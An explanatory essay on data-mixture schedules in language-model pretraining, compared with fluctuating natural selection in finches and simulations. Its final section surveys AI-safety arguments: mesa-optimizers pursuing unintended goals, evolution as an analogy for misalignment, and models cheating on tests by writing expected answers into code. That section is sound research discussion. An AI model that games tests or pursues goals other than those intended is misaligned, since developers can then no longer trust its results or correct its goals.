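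In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested whether real networks learn such priors. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences for which they could calculate the ideal prediction. One model saw sequences of coin flips in which the probability of a one was either 0.2 or 0.8, and another saw sequences in which it could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. On new sequences with probability 0.2 or 0.8, the first model's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290 bits that Bayes' rule gives for the two priors.

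In a closer parallel to a data mixture, each sequence came from one of three families of sources, and the model had to infer which. After four tokens, the losses of two four-layer models were within about 0.005 and 0.003 bits of the ideal. Feder and Urbanke also scrambled the token labels at test time, creating a kind of source that was absent from training. After 1,024 tokens, the loss was still 2.309 bits higher than it would have been with the true source known, close to the Bayesian predictor's excess of 2.299 bits. Evidence from the context can only shift belief among sources that the prior includes. A late phase that introduces an entirely new kind of text, such as long reasoning traces, may therefore change more than one that raises the weight of a kind already in the training data.

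These networks trained for a long time on at most 64 different symbols, and their mixtures never changed during training. A language model in a short late phase probably moves only part of the way to its new ideal predictions. In the example above, a model that kept its old probability of 0.46 would have an extra loss of 0.18 each time the phrase occurred. The phrase occurs about 17 times per million tokens, so this would raise the average loss by only three millionths, and training on that phrase alone would change the model very slowly. The model would learn much faster if its predictions for thousands of phrases shifted together, which could happen if they all depended on a shared representation of "this is probably mathematics".

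### When the model can't learn everything

Because a real model has limited capacity, mixture weights affect what it learns at all. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented biographies with five facts each, such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them into educational web text. They trained 410-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, with 1.28 million biographies. When biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, the models recalled almost none of the facts. At 40%, they recalled about 80%.

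More training didn't solve the problem. When a smaller set of biographies made up 20% of the training data, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after 512 billion tokens, by which time it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. A simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line between two points, showed a similar threshold.

These results can't come from uncertainty about the source. A question about an invented person's birthplace clearly belongs to the biographies, so an unlimited predictor would answer it correctly at any share above zero. Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack, in which the model does best to spend its capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. Let $r$ be the share of biographies, $p$ how often each fact appears within them, and $F(M)$ the lowest possible loss on web text for a model of capacity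 $M$. The facts are worth learning only if

$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,p \;>\; -F'(M)$$

The right-hand side is the loss that the last unit of capacity saves on web text. While web text still offers a better return, the best model ignores the biographies completely. If the loss on web text falls as $M^{-\alpha}$, the critical share is proportional to

$$r_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

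A larger model can therefore learn facts from data that makes up a smaller share of the mixture. Gu and colleagues measured how common a fact had to be for models of different sizes to learn it. The exponent relating this frequency to model size was 1.152, reasonably close to the predicted 1.283 for such a simple theory.

The theory also explains why discarding some of the biographies can help a model learn more of them. If their total share of the training data stays the same, each remaining fact appears more often. In one set of runs, keeping only a quarter of the biographies raised accuracy from near zero to 23.5%, which suggests that the model learned nearly all of that quarter. Keeping 62.5% left accuracy near zero.

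The thresholds are so sharp partly because all the facts are equally common. Dai and Zheng assume instead that each source contains skills ranging from very common to very rare. Sources share the common ones, such as basic grammar and arithmetic, and differ in the rare ones, which compete for capacity. The cost of what a model has not learned from source $i$ is then $w_i c_i x_i^{-b_i}$, where $x_i$ is the number of its skills the model covers and $c_i$ and $b_i$ are constants. For two sources with the same constants, the best allocation satisfies

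$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{1/(b+1)}$$

With $b=0.3$, close to the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured on web text, raising the share of mathematics from 5% to 40% increases the ratio of mathematical to web skills about sevenfold. The change is large but gradual. Gu and colleagues also expect thresholds to be less visible in ordinary datasets, although an individual fact may still have a frequency below which the model doesn't learn it.

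Both theories describe the best model of a given size and assume that training finds something close to it. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) states this assumption as a hypothesis. The assumption is less plausible for a short late phase. OLMo 2's developers raised the share of Wikipedia from about 0.1% to 7%, which could put many more facts above the threshold, but the phase lasted only 50 billion tokens. In the biography experiments, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew at least exponentially as the biographies' share of the data fell. The best model for a late phase may therefore be very different from the best model for the phase before it, and the late phase may end long before training gets there.

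### Is a schedule just one averaged objective?

One reply is that the objective never really changes. If a model spends nine tenths of training on web text and one tenth on mathematics, perhaps we can treat it as having trained on a single mixture of 90% and 10% all along. The averaged weights would be

$$\bar w_i = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T w_i(t)\,dt$$

and the order of the data would be a detail of how developers carry out the optimisation.

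A fixed mixture represents one trade-off between the losses on its sources. Choi and colleagues call a model Pareto optimal if no other model is better on one source without being worse on another. The losses of all such models form a front, and changing the mixture weights moves the model along it, for example towards a lower loss on mathematics and a higher one on web text. If a schedule were equivalent to its average mixture, reordering the data would leave the model at the same point on the front.

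Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, tested this with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Every run used 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion of mathematics, with the same learning-rate schedule:

| Order of the data | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Fixed mixture | 31.40 | 27.67 |
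| Fixed mixture, with errors in mathematics counting double | 32.27 | 38.59 |

The first three runs have the same averaged weights, yet their GSM8K scores range from almost zero to 37. The MMLU scores are weaker evidence, because guessing would score 25 and each configuration seems to have been run once. But the GSM8K difference is far too large to be chance, and it rules out the simple version of the reply.

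The last run did better than the other three on both tests without seeing any more mathematics. Its mixture weights were unchanged, but its population loss was different because errors on mathematics counted for more. Its expected gradient was proportional to that of a mixture with seven parts knowledge to two parts mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that a mixture weight normally controls both how much text the model sees from a source and how strongly errors on that text affect the updates. Two runs can have the same population loss but different amounts of gradient noise, so even a complete description of the objective doesn't determine the finished model.

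The averaged objective may not explain the final losses even if we weight each token by the learning rate at which the model saw it. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* calculated the total weight this gives to mathematics. With a constant learning rate and 25% mathematics, an abrupt switch and a gradual increase gave it the same total weight, but the final losses on mathematics were 1.472 and 1.481. That gap is about four times the largest difference between repeated runs of the same model. With a falling learning rate and 10% mathematics, one gradual schedule gave mathematics about 31% more weight than a steady 20% mixture over the last half, but its loss was still slightly higher, at 1.614 compared with 1.611.

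An invented example with two parameters shows why no average will do. Suppose the losses in the two phases are

$$J_1 = \tfrac12\left(x^2+0.1\,y^2\right),\qquad J_2=\tfrac12\left((x-1)^2+0.1\,(y-1)^2\right)$$

The first phase pulls both parameters towards 0 and the second pulls both towards 1. The curvature is 1 in the $x$ direction and 0.1 in the $y$ direction. If the model begins the second phase at $(0,0)$ and $R$ is the sum of the learning rates since then, small updates without noise lead to

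$$x = 1-e^{-R},\qquad y = 1-e^{-0.1R}$$

At $R=2$ the parameters are at 0.86 in the steep direction, close to the new optimum, and 0.18 in the shallow direction, still close to the old one. A fixed mixture with weight $w$ on the second loss has its minimum at $x=y=w$. Since the two parameters aren't equal, they don't minimise any weighted average of the two losses.

In this example the schedule is also inefficient. It ends with $J_2$ at 0.043 and $J_1$ at 0.375. Training to the minimum loss on a fixed mixture with $w=0.72$ would give the same $J_2$ and a lower $J_1$, 0.286. Real training rarely reaches the minimum and has limited data, so a schedule can do better than every fixed mixture that researchers try.

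Choi and colleagues found such a case in translation. They had about 41 million English-to-French examples but only 0.6 million English-to-Romanian ones. Training on French first and then on both for the last ninth of the run gave a lower loss on Romanian than any fixed mixture, and the model still translated into French reasonably well. Mixing in Romanian from the start led to overfitting before the model had finished learning French. A control run that restarted the learning rate without changing the data did not match the two-phase result. When both languages had plenty of data, as with French and Chinese, training in two phases did not improve on fixed mixtures.

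### The case for a single objective

The fact that order matters doesn't prove that the two phases have different optima. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, where bad data are only noisier than good data, the same parameters are best throughout, but the timing of the good data can still affect the final loss. The theory in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* also has a shared optimum, since the same parameters minimise the loss on both web text and mathematics.

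On this view, a late phase gives the model more information about a single target. This fits much of the data developers add. Mathematical text uses ordinary grammar, and web text contains some arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that adding mathematics could lower the loss on web text after fine-tuning, which would be unlikely if the two were mostly in conflict.

*Beyond Data Schedule* also contains a theoretical model with a shared optimum, which helps show when that assumption is safe. Inputs from its two sources share no features, so each source determines a different part of the parameters. A single model can combine the two parts and be perfect on both sources, even if their best parameters are completely different. This corresponds to the earlier case in which the context reveals its source. Two sources can share an optimum if the model can always tell them apart, or if they agree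 whenever it can't, provided it has enough capacity for both.

The idea of quality as reduced noise carries over less well to language models. Zhu and colleagues use squared error, so random errors that average to zero don't change the best prediction. With next-token loss, the model should predict the errors too. If the correct answer follows a certain sum 90% of the time in web text and 99% of the time in a curated textbook, the ideal model gives that answer a probability of 0.90 for the web text and 0.99 for the textbook. A program that always picks the most likely token would give the same answer in both cases, but the ideal predictor has changed, even though both sources cover the same arithmetic.

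### Does this hold for instruction data?

A shared optimum is hardest to defend for instruction data. On a web page, a question may be followed by another question, an advertisement, a joke or a wrong answer, whereas in instruction data a direct answer almost always follows. The web continuations are different kinds of text from a direct answer, not noisy copies of it, so a predictor given only the question must divide its probability among all of them. Raising the weight of instruction data should then move probability towards direct answers, just as raising the weight of mathematics moved it towards digits.

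Formatting can reduce the conflict. If special markers always surround the turns of a conversation, the model can distinguish instruction data from web pages and learn to predict each differently. When Olmo 3 was trained with such markers, it began to produce them in its answers. This problem looks like a shift in the prior, since an ordinary question had become enough to bring out the format of instruction data. The markers were replaced with blank lines, which make instruction data look more like ordinary text, so the share of instruction data in the mixture probably matters more.

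Bilibili's model scored lower on HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test, when its late phase included instruction data, which also suggests this. Training on questions and answers might well make a model worse at continuing a story, though the lower score could also come from losing the natural text that the instruction data replaced.

Other experiments show little conflict. Liu and colleagues added instruction data to their mixture, but after fine-tuning on general instructions, it made almost no difference to the 1-billion-parameter model's loss on instructions or web text. This could mean that the two kinds of text fit together easily, or that the model learned little from so few instructions at a falling learning rate. Tu and colleagues cite evidence that as little as 1% instruction data in mid-training can reduce the instruction tuning a model needs later, but this doesn't show whether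 predictions for ordinary text changed too.

A direct test would compare the model's probabilities before and after the late phase on prompts that could begin either a web page or a conversation, with the usual control run on the old mixture. If a changed prior over sources explains the difference, it should be largest for short, ambiguous prompts and shrink as more context makes the source clear.

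### Are benchmark scores the steadier target?

If the population loss changes from phase to phase, benchmark scores may be a better candidate for a constant objective, since developers often judge early and late mixtures on many of the same tests. In the two-level formula, the scores replace $L_{\text{target}}$, and each new mixture is an attempt to improve them. This describes the developers' behaviour well and explains why they would change the training loss on purpose.

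But developers can change the target. They choose which tests to include and how much each counts, and they can revise both when a model turns out to be weak at something. The measure can also change between phases. For Olmo 3, it changed from the loss of tiny models on benchmark text to the scores of full-sized models. Thudi and colleagues optimised mixtures separately for three question-answering benchmarks and a collection of mathematical web pages, because their method can't find weights without a definite target.

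Benchmark scores also affect the model only indirectly, through the choice of mixture. The training program computes the gradient of the next-token loss on each batch, including text unrelated to any benchmark, and never the gradient of the developers' average benchmark score. Two mixtures with the same average score can therefore have different population losses and produce models that differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure.

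## How does this compare with natural selection in changing environments?

Evolutionary biologists have a similar problem with the word "fitness". Natural selection always favours the types that leave more descendants, but which types do so depends on the environment, which changes. One can describe this as a single objective or as a series of different ones. Writers on AI often use evolution as a guide to what training will produce, so it matters how closely the two resemble each other when the data mixture changes partway through training.

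### Finches in wet and dry years

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in some trait, offspring inherit the difference, and the difference affects survival or reproduction. In the simplest models, the fitness of a type is the average number of surviving offspring per individual. The selective environment is whatever determines which types do better at a given time, such as food, weather and other species. Biologists call selection "fluctuating" when its strength or direction varies over time.

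The best-known case comes from Daphne Major, a Galápagos island where Peter and Rosemary Grant began tracking finches in 1973. Only 24 mm of rain fell in 1977. The medium ground finches ate most of the small seeds and then had to turn to large, hard ones, which only birds with large beaks could crack. Grant and Grant report in *Evolution of Darwin's finches* that 85% of the population died. Open University teaching material gives the average beak size as about 9.2 mm before the drought and 9.7 mm after.

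Biologists measure such an episode by its selection differential $S$, the difference between the average trait of the survivors and the average before selection, in standard deviations. The next generation should then change by

$$R = h^2 S$$

where the heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genes that parents pass on. For beak depth in 1977, $S$ was +0.80 in males and +0.69 in females. Heritabilities for these finches are between 0.5 and 0.9, so a single drought can visibly change the population.

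The El Niño of 1982–83 then brought 1,359 mm of rain. Vines smothered the plants that bear large seeds, and *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches* (Gibbs and Grant, 1987) found that small seeds rose from 20% of the seed supply by weight to more than 80%. When drought returned in 1985, it favoured small beaks, though less strongly than the first drought had favoured large ones. Another drought in 1988–89 had no selective effect on beaks. *Population Biology and Speciation* (Grant and Grant, 2005) concludes that no two droughts have the same effects, because the outcome depends on which seeds are plentiful at the start and on how the finches have already evolved.

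The clearest contrast with 1977 came in 2004, when 25 mm of rain fell. This time selection favored shallower beaks, with a selection differential for beak depth of −0.94 in males and −0.91 in females. About 150 large ground finches lived on the island, compared with a few visitors in 1977, and they had eaten most of the large seeds. The next generation's beaks were 0.70 standard deviations smaller, within the predicted range of 0.66 to 1.00. Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin’s Finches*, present several lines of evidence that the large ground finches were responsible, but they note that only replicated experiments could prove it.

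Selection in opposite directions need not return a population to its starting point. In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches*, Grant and Grant report that significant selection on the medium ground finch's size favored larger birds as often as smaller ones. In 2001, the birds still differed clearly from those of 1973 in body size and beak shape. Bell (2010) writes in *Fluctuating selection* that the reversal after 1983 more or less restored the earlier state, which fairly describes beak size but not body size or beak shape.

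Bell also surveyed long-term studies of other species, including snails, sticklebacks and water fleas. In most of them, the variation in selection from one period to the next was larger than its average strength, so its direction probably often reversed. But errors in small samples make selection look more variable than it is, and Bell calls the evidence inconclusive.

### Why growth follows the geometric mean

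Over several generations, fitnesses multiply. If a type starts with $N_0$ individuals and has fitness $W_t$ in generation $t$, its numbers after $T$ generations are

$$N_T = N_0\,W_0W_1\cdots W_{T-1}$$

Its growth per generation is therefore the geometric mean of the fitnesses:

$$G = \left(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}W_t\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\ln W_t\right)$$

Suppose a type has one generation a year, with a fitness of 1.5 in wet years and 0.6 in dry years, and wet and dry years alternate. Each pair of years multiplies its population by 0.9, so 100 individuals become 150, then 90, then 135, then 81. The population shrinks by about 5% a year, leaving about 35 individuals after twenty years, even though the arithmetic mean of the two fitnesses is 1.05. A type with a fitness of exactly 1 every year would replace it.

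The result is different if both conditions occur in the same year. If half the individuals live on the wet side of an island and half on the dry side, and their offspring spread out evenly again, the population does grow by 5% a year. This is because variation among individuals within a generation averages out, unlike variation between generations, which slows growth.

Next-token loss is also based on a geometric mean. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens, and the geometric mean of those probabilities is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average loss per token. A model that gives half the tokens a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1 has an average probability of 0.5, but its loss is the same as if it had given every token 0.3. One very bad prediction can outweigh several good ones, just as one disastrous year can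 outweigh several good years.

Autzen and Okasha (2022) point out in *On geometric mean fitness* that geometric-mean fitness predicts the eventual winner in large populations that can grow without limit, but may be a poor guide to small populations or the next few generations. *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift* (2023) gives a simulated example with an effective population of 1,000, in which a new mutant had a geometric-mean fitness of 0.9936 relative to the original type. By that measure it should have declined, but it took over the whole population.

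### Does "maximise fitness" name one goal?

In 1932, the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to each genotype as a map assigns a height to each place. If the environment changes, so do the heights. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (2026) credits David Merrell with calling the result a fitness seascape, and Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig with developing it into a formal theory. The fitness of genotype $g$ is then

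$$F(g)=f(g,e(t))$$

where $e(t)$ is the environment at time $t$. In this theory, the result depends partly on whether mutation and selection can keep up with the environment.

A host's immune system can also change the seascape. *Inferring fitness seascapes from evolutionary histories* (Gao, Lee and Barton, 2025) uses genetic sequences of HIV to estimate how selection on the virus changes over time within individual patients. It finds that mutations that help the virus escape T cells, a type of immune cell, become less beneficial as the T-cell response approaches its peak.

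The population loss $J_w(\theta)$ has the same form as a fitness seascape, with parameters in place of the genotype and the mixture in place of the environment. We can describe either one as a fixed function of two variables or a changing function of one. The choice doesn't affect how a population evolves or a model trains, because selection and training respond only to the current values of fitness and loss.

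Biologists and philosophers also disagree about what fitness is. Takacs and Bourrat criticised philosophers who define it as the geometric mean, and argued that a continuous growth rate is a more general measure. Autzen and Okasha agree with part of the criticism, but reply that there is "no universally correct measure". For example, one measure counts all the offspring a female is expected to have, while another is a growth rate that gives more weight to offspring born early. The measure that predicts the outcome depends on whether crowding mainly kills adults, kills the young or reduces births. Autzen and Okasha favour judging a measure by whether the type that maximises it could resist invasion by rare competitors. Takacs and Bourrat answer in *Context Matters* that it is unclear whether most philosophers had the more sophisticated measures in mind.

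"Leave more descendants" is therefore similar to the loss formula, which stays the same while the function it produces changes. The long-run growth rate is closer to a single objective across environments, but it can only be calculated if they follow a stable pattern. If half of all years are dry, for example, we can calculate which type will do best in the long run. A training run that switches once from web text to a curated mixture has no recurring pattern, and the average of its mixtures does not predict the result either, as the previous section explained.

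### Simulations with changing goals

Computer simulations can test whether a history of changing environments has lasting effects. In *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (2007), Kashtan, Noor and Alon counted how many generations an initially random population needed to reach a goal. Evolution could be much faster when the goals changed and each new goal shared sub-problems with the previous ones. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this speed-up.

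Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, looked at what such a history does to the genomes. They evolved small circuits made of logic gates, and defined fitness as the share of possible inputs for which a circuit gave the right answer. Two of the goals were

$$G_1 = (x\ \mathrm{XOR}\ y)\ \mathrm{OR}\ (w\ \mathrm{XOR}\ z),\qquad G_2 = (x\ \mathrm{EQ}\ y)\ \mathrm{OR}\ (w\ \mathrm{XOR}\ z)$$

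XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and EQ is true when they are the same. The goal changed every 20 generations in runs of 100,000 generations, while control populations kept a single goal.

After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing goals could often adapt to a new goal within one generation, usually through one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved with one goal took about twelve times as many generations to adapt to a new one and needed about five times as many mutations. The populations with changing goals had developed circuits with separate modules, and certain positions in the genome worked like switches that changed one module without disturbing the others.

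This history also helped with some new goals. Parter and colleagues replaced one module of the goal with a function new to the circuits and put both kinds of population in competition. Descendants of the changing-goal population took over in about 70% of runs. With randomly chosen goals, neither group had an advantage. Switching between random goals usually produced populations that could not adapt quickly to either one. In simulations of folding RNA molecules, a changing history helped with new combinations of familiar modules but not significantly with unfamiliar modules. So the populations evolved to adapt quickly to a particular family of goals.

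Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, varied how often the environment changed. They simulated networks of genes that produce a pattern of traits, and rotated the target among three of the eight patterns in a family. All eight patterns combined the same modules. Over 24 million generations, the results depended strongly on the rate of switching:

| Generations between switches | What the evolved network tended to produce |
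|---|---|
| 2 | one compromise pattern, which matched none of the targets |
| 40,000 | all three targets and, less often, three new combinations |
| 2 million | the first two targets |
| 4 million | only the first target |

No switching rate produced all eight patterns on its own. Producing them all required a small fitness penalty for each connection in the network, which favoured simpler networks. Without this penalty, the match to past targets kept improving while the match to the whole family eventually got worse, as happens when a machine-learning model overfits.

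The first row resembles training on a fixed mixture, where the sources alternate so quickly that the result is a compromise between them. The last row is a poor guide to language models, because OLMo 2 7B spent nearly 99% of its training on one mixture and still improved greatly at mathematics during a short late phase. The simulated networks, by contrast, had adapted so completely to the first target that they could hardly produce anything else.

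### Matching the terms

Kouvaris and colleagues compare slow switching to a high learning rate, because a population adapts more to each environment when it stays there longer. For a single trait, we can make the comparison more precise. Bell simulated populations in which the best value of a trait kept changing and the average followed with a lag. Suppose the best value in generation $t$ is $o_t$ and fitness falls off around it as a bell curve with variance $\omega^2$. If the trait has variance $P$ and heritability $h^2$, and both stay constant, the average trait changes as

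$$z_{t+1} = (1-k)\,z_t + k\,o_t,\qquad k = h^2\,\frac{P}{P+\omega^2}$$

This is the same kind of moving average that describes AdamW, with $k$ in place of $\eta\lambda$. If $k$ is 0.1, the population covers 65% of the distance to a new optimum in ten generations, and if $k$ is 0.02, it covers 18%. In this simple case, the main terms correspond as follows:

| Natural selection | Training |
|---|---|
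| selective environment | data mixture |
| fitness of each genotype in that environment | population loss for each set of parameters |
| strength of selection combined with heritable variation | learning rate |
| inherited genome | parameters from earlier phases |
| generations in one environment | updates in one phase |

The learning rate corresponds to the strength of selection and heritability together, because strong selection has no lasting effect on a trait that offspring don't inherit. Developers can set the learning rate separately from the data mixture, whereas a drought changes both which beaks are best and how strongly selection acts. For the finches, selection differentials were typically only 0.03 to 0.06 but approached 1 in the worst years, so rare, extreme environments had the largest effects. In most late phases of pretraining, by contrast, developers change the mixture while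 lowering the learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

Some researchers see more than an analogy between evolution and learning. *Evolutionary Connectionism* argues that the two share algorithmic principles, and Kouvaris and colleagues build on a result that some gene networks evolve in a way mathematically equivalent to how neural networks learn. But these claims concern systems that learn which traits occur together, so they don't show that evolution is equivalent to training a language model with gradients.

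### Does order matter?

In the moving average, recent environments have more influence than old ones, so their order matters. In the simplest model of selection it does not. Suppose types A and B reproduce asexually, no mutations occur, and each type's fitness depends only on the current environment. The ratio of their numbers is then

$$\frac{n_A(T)}{n_B(T)} = \frac{n_A(0)}{n_B(0)}\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{W_A(e_t)}{W_B(e_t)}$$

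The order of good and bad years doesn't affect the final proportions of two types if each type's numbers are simply multiplied by its fitness every year. Suppose type A has fitness 1.5 in wet years and 0.6 in dry years, and type B always has fitness 1. If they start in equal numbers, A makes up 26% of the population after ten wet years and ten dry ones, in any order.

In a small population, though, the order can affect the outcome even without new mutations. Halfway through, A makes up 98% of the population if the wet years come first and 0.6% if the dry years come first. In a population of 100, 0.6% is less than one individual, so A would probably die out before the rain returned.

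New variation makes the order of environments matter in large populations too. In a population of clones with a fixed stock of types, selection uses up the variation, so the population responds less and less. If the types initially follow a bell curve, $k$ falls as $1/(t+\text{constant})$, which gives every past environment equal weight. Mutation and sexual reproduction can replace the lost variation and keep $k$ from falling, so that recent environments count for more. Similarly, updates in the AdamW average would keep equal weights only if $\eta\lambda$ fell in inverse proportion to time.

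A mutation's effect on fitness can also depend on which other mutations are present, which biologists call epistasis. The earlier history can then determine what is possible later. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) explains that without epistasis, later changes don't depend on earlier ones.

Richard Lenski's long-running experiment tracked twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in an environment with plenty of citrate, which the bacteria couldn't use as food. One population evolved this ability after 15 years, and no other had done so after 30 (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted that population from frozen samples of different ages and found that citrate use evolved again more readily from later samples, so earlier mutations had probably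 made it more likely. This shows that the order of mutations can matter, but because all twelve populations lived in the same conditions, the experiment didn't test whether the order of environments matters.

Gradient training has a close parallel to epistasis. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses on two sources, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ the matrices of second derivatives, all measured at the starting parameters $\theta$. One step on A followed by one on B gives approximately

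$$\theta_{AB} \approx \theta-\eta\,(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Bg_A$$

Reversing the order changes only the last term, so the difference is

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx\eta^2\left(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B\right)$$

The term $H_Bg_A$ describes how a step on A changes the gradient on B, much as epistasis means that one mutation changes the effect of another. The order of two small steps makes very little difference, so alternating rapidly between sources is nearly the same as mixing them. Over long blocks of training, the order can matter a great deal. In the experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, putting mathematics first instead of last removed almost all of the model's GSM8K score.

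### Why breeding is a closer comparison

Developers choose a data mixture because they want certain abilities, whereas nobody chose the rainfall on Daphne Major to produce a particular beak. When developers compare mixtures in trial runs, they are like breeders choosing which plants to use for the next generation. Breeders also get changes they didn't select for, because traits are linked. In the finches that the Grants studied in 2004, beak depth and width were so strongly correlated that their separate effects on survival couldn't be measured. Choosing data by one benchmark can likewise change other abilities, as happened in several late phases of training.

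Within a training run, developers have less direct control than breeders, because they set the mixture and the learning rate but don't choose individual updates. Bell describes a barley population that is a closer comparison. Growers crossed 30 varieties and then propagated the offspring for many years under ordinary farming conditions in California, without consciously selecting plants. People determined the environment, and the population changed through differences in survival and reproduction.

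Breeding and natural selection both act on variation that already exists or arises by chance, whereas a training program calculates how to improve the parameters at every update. A model doesn't have to wait for a useful random change the way the bacteria did with citrate. But neither a gradient nor a generation of selection reflects future conditions. In a late phase, only the developers know what data will come next, and they can plan the learning rate to suit it.

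A population can keep rare types that become useful when conditions change, while a training run normally updates one set of parameters. This difference matters less than one might expect in the simulations by Parter and colleagues, where populations with changing goals had less genetic variation than those with a fixed goal because each genome had become ready for several goals.

A bigger difference is that a single training batch can mix several kinds of data. During OLMo 2's late phase, a batch could contain web pages, mathematics and instructions, so the change was more like a larger share of an island becoming dry than like a drought following a wet year. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that separate modules can evolve without fluctuating goals when one genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions. This is closer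 to a language model's task, since the model must predict both web text and mathematics and use the context to tell them apart.

Finally, most language models go through only a few changes of mixture, and the earlier mixtures don't usually return, whereas the logic circuits went through about 5,000 changes of goal. A model entering its first late phase is more like one of the control populations, which had evolved with a single goal and adapted slowly to a new one. Even the circuits that could adapt quickly lost this ability within a few tens of generations when their goal stopped changing and selection slightly favoured smaller circuits.

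## What does it imply for arguments about a trained model's values?

Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many people use contraception and some choose to have no children. Several writers on AI safety argue from this that training a model on an objective need not produce a model that values that objective. They usually treat the objective as fixed, but a late training phase changes it. This may weaken or strengthen the argument.

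### The argument from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced much of the vocabulary of this debate in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base optimizer is the training algorithm, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to change the model. A trained model may itself search through possible plans for ones that score well by some criterion. Such a model is called a mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which can be anything that led to good results in training.

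Their simplest example is an agent trained to reach the doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, only the agent that looks for doors still does what the programmers wanted.

They also use the example of evolution, which produced brains that pursue goals, though people rarely care how common their genes are in the population. They warn in a footnote that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

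Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives evolution much more weight in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an influential 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He calls human evolution the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence. Humans did not adopt that process's goal, although their ancestors were "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else". He also gives a reason to expect the same of AI. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a model with unwanted goals may behave well on every training example, which leaves training nothing to correct.

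Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to food in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Genes that made sugar taste good could evolve much more easily than genes for wanting nutrition itself. Sweetness was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to manufacture sweets.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticises this reasoning but accepts a weak version of it, that a process selecting by one criterion can produce something with other goals, as happened with humans. It argues that evolution doesn't show how likely this is for AI, since researchers can now watch how trained models behave in unfamiliar situations. A commenter restates the argument without evolution: we can't tell from low loss on the training data how a model achieves it, so we can't infer much about its behaviour elsewhere. This version seems the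 hardest to dispute, and the red doors illustrate it as well as human evolution does.

### Reward and loss as causes, not goals

Alex Turner questions whether we should expect a model to value its training signal. His 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If eating pizza earns the reward, such an agent would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward directly. Turner argues that common reinforcement-learning methods will not generally produce such agents. Reward changes the network, and the resulting agent may care about pizza or about something else that accompanied reward in training.

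Models often cheat on their tests, which looks like evidence against Turner's claim. He replies on his website, TurnTrout, that a model which writes a test's expected answers into its code has found an unintended solution to the task, rather than searched for whatever would maximise its reward signal. An objection that is harder to answer is that a simple training algorithm could produce a model that does its own planning or learning, and nothing prevents that inner process from pursuing reward. Turner's claim is therefore better read as describing what usually happens.

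If he is right, a mismatch between the training signal and the model's goals is normal and isn't a failure in itself. Developers need a model whose goals are acceptable, not one that values reward, and the red-door problem still applies to meeting that need.

The same distinction holds in pretraining, where a model can become very good at prediction without any preference for low loss.

### Is training enough like evolution?

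Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that two levels of optimization shaped humans, a structure that AI training lacks. Evolution selects genomes, and each genome sets up a brain that learns from experience. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Evolution then takes one small step, and most of what the brain learned is lost.

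On this view, ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. The brain of a modern person who uses contraception learned from modern data from the start, so her behaviour can't show how a trained model will respond to unfamiliar inputs.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that this is hardly reassuring. If people with nearly the same genes come to want different things because they grew up with different data, then values depend heavily on the details of training, which developers keep changing. This reply makes the timing and content of training data more important, though it doesn't save the original analogy.

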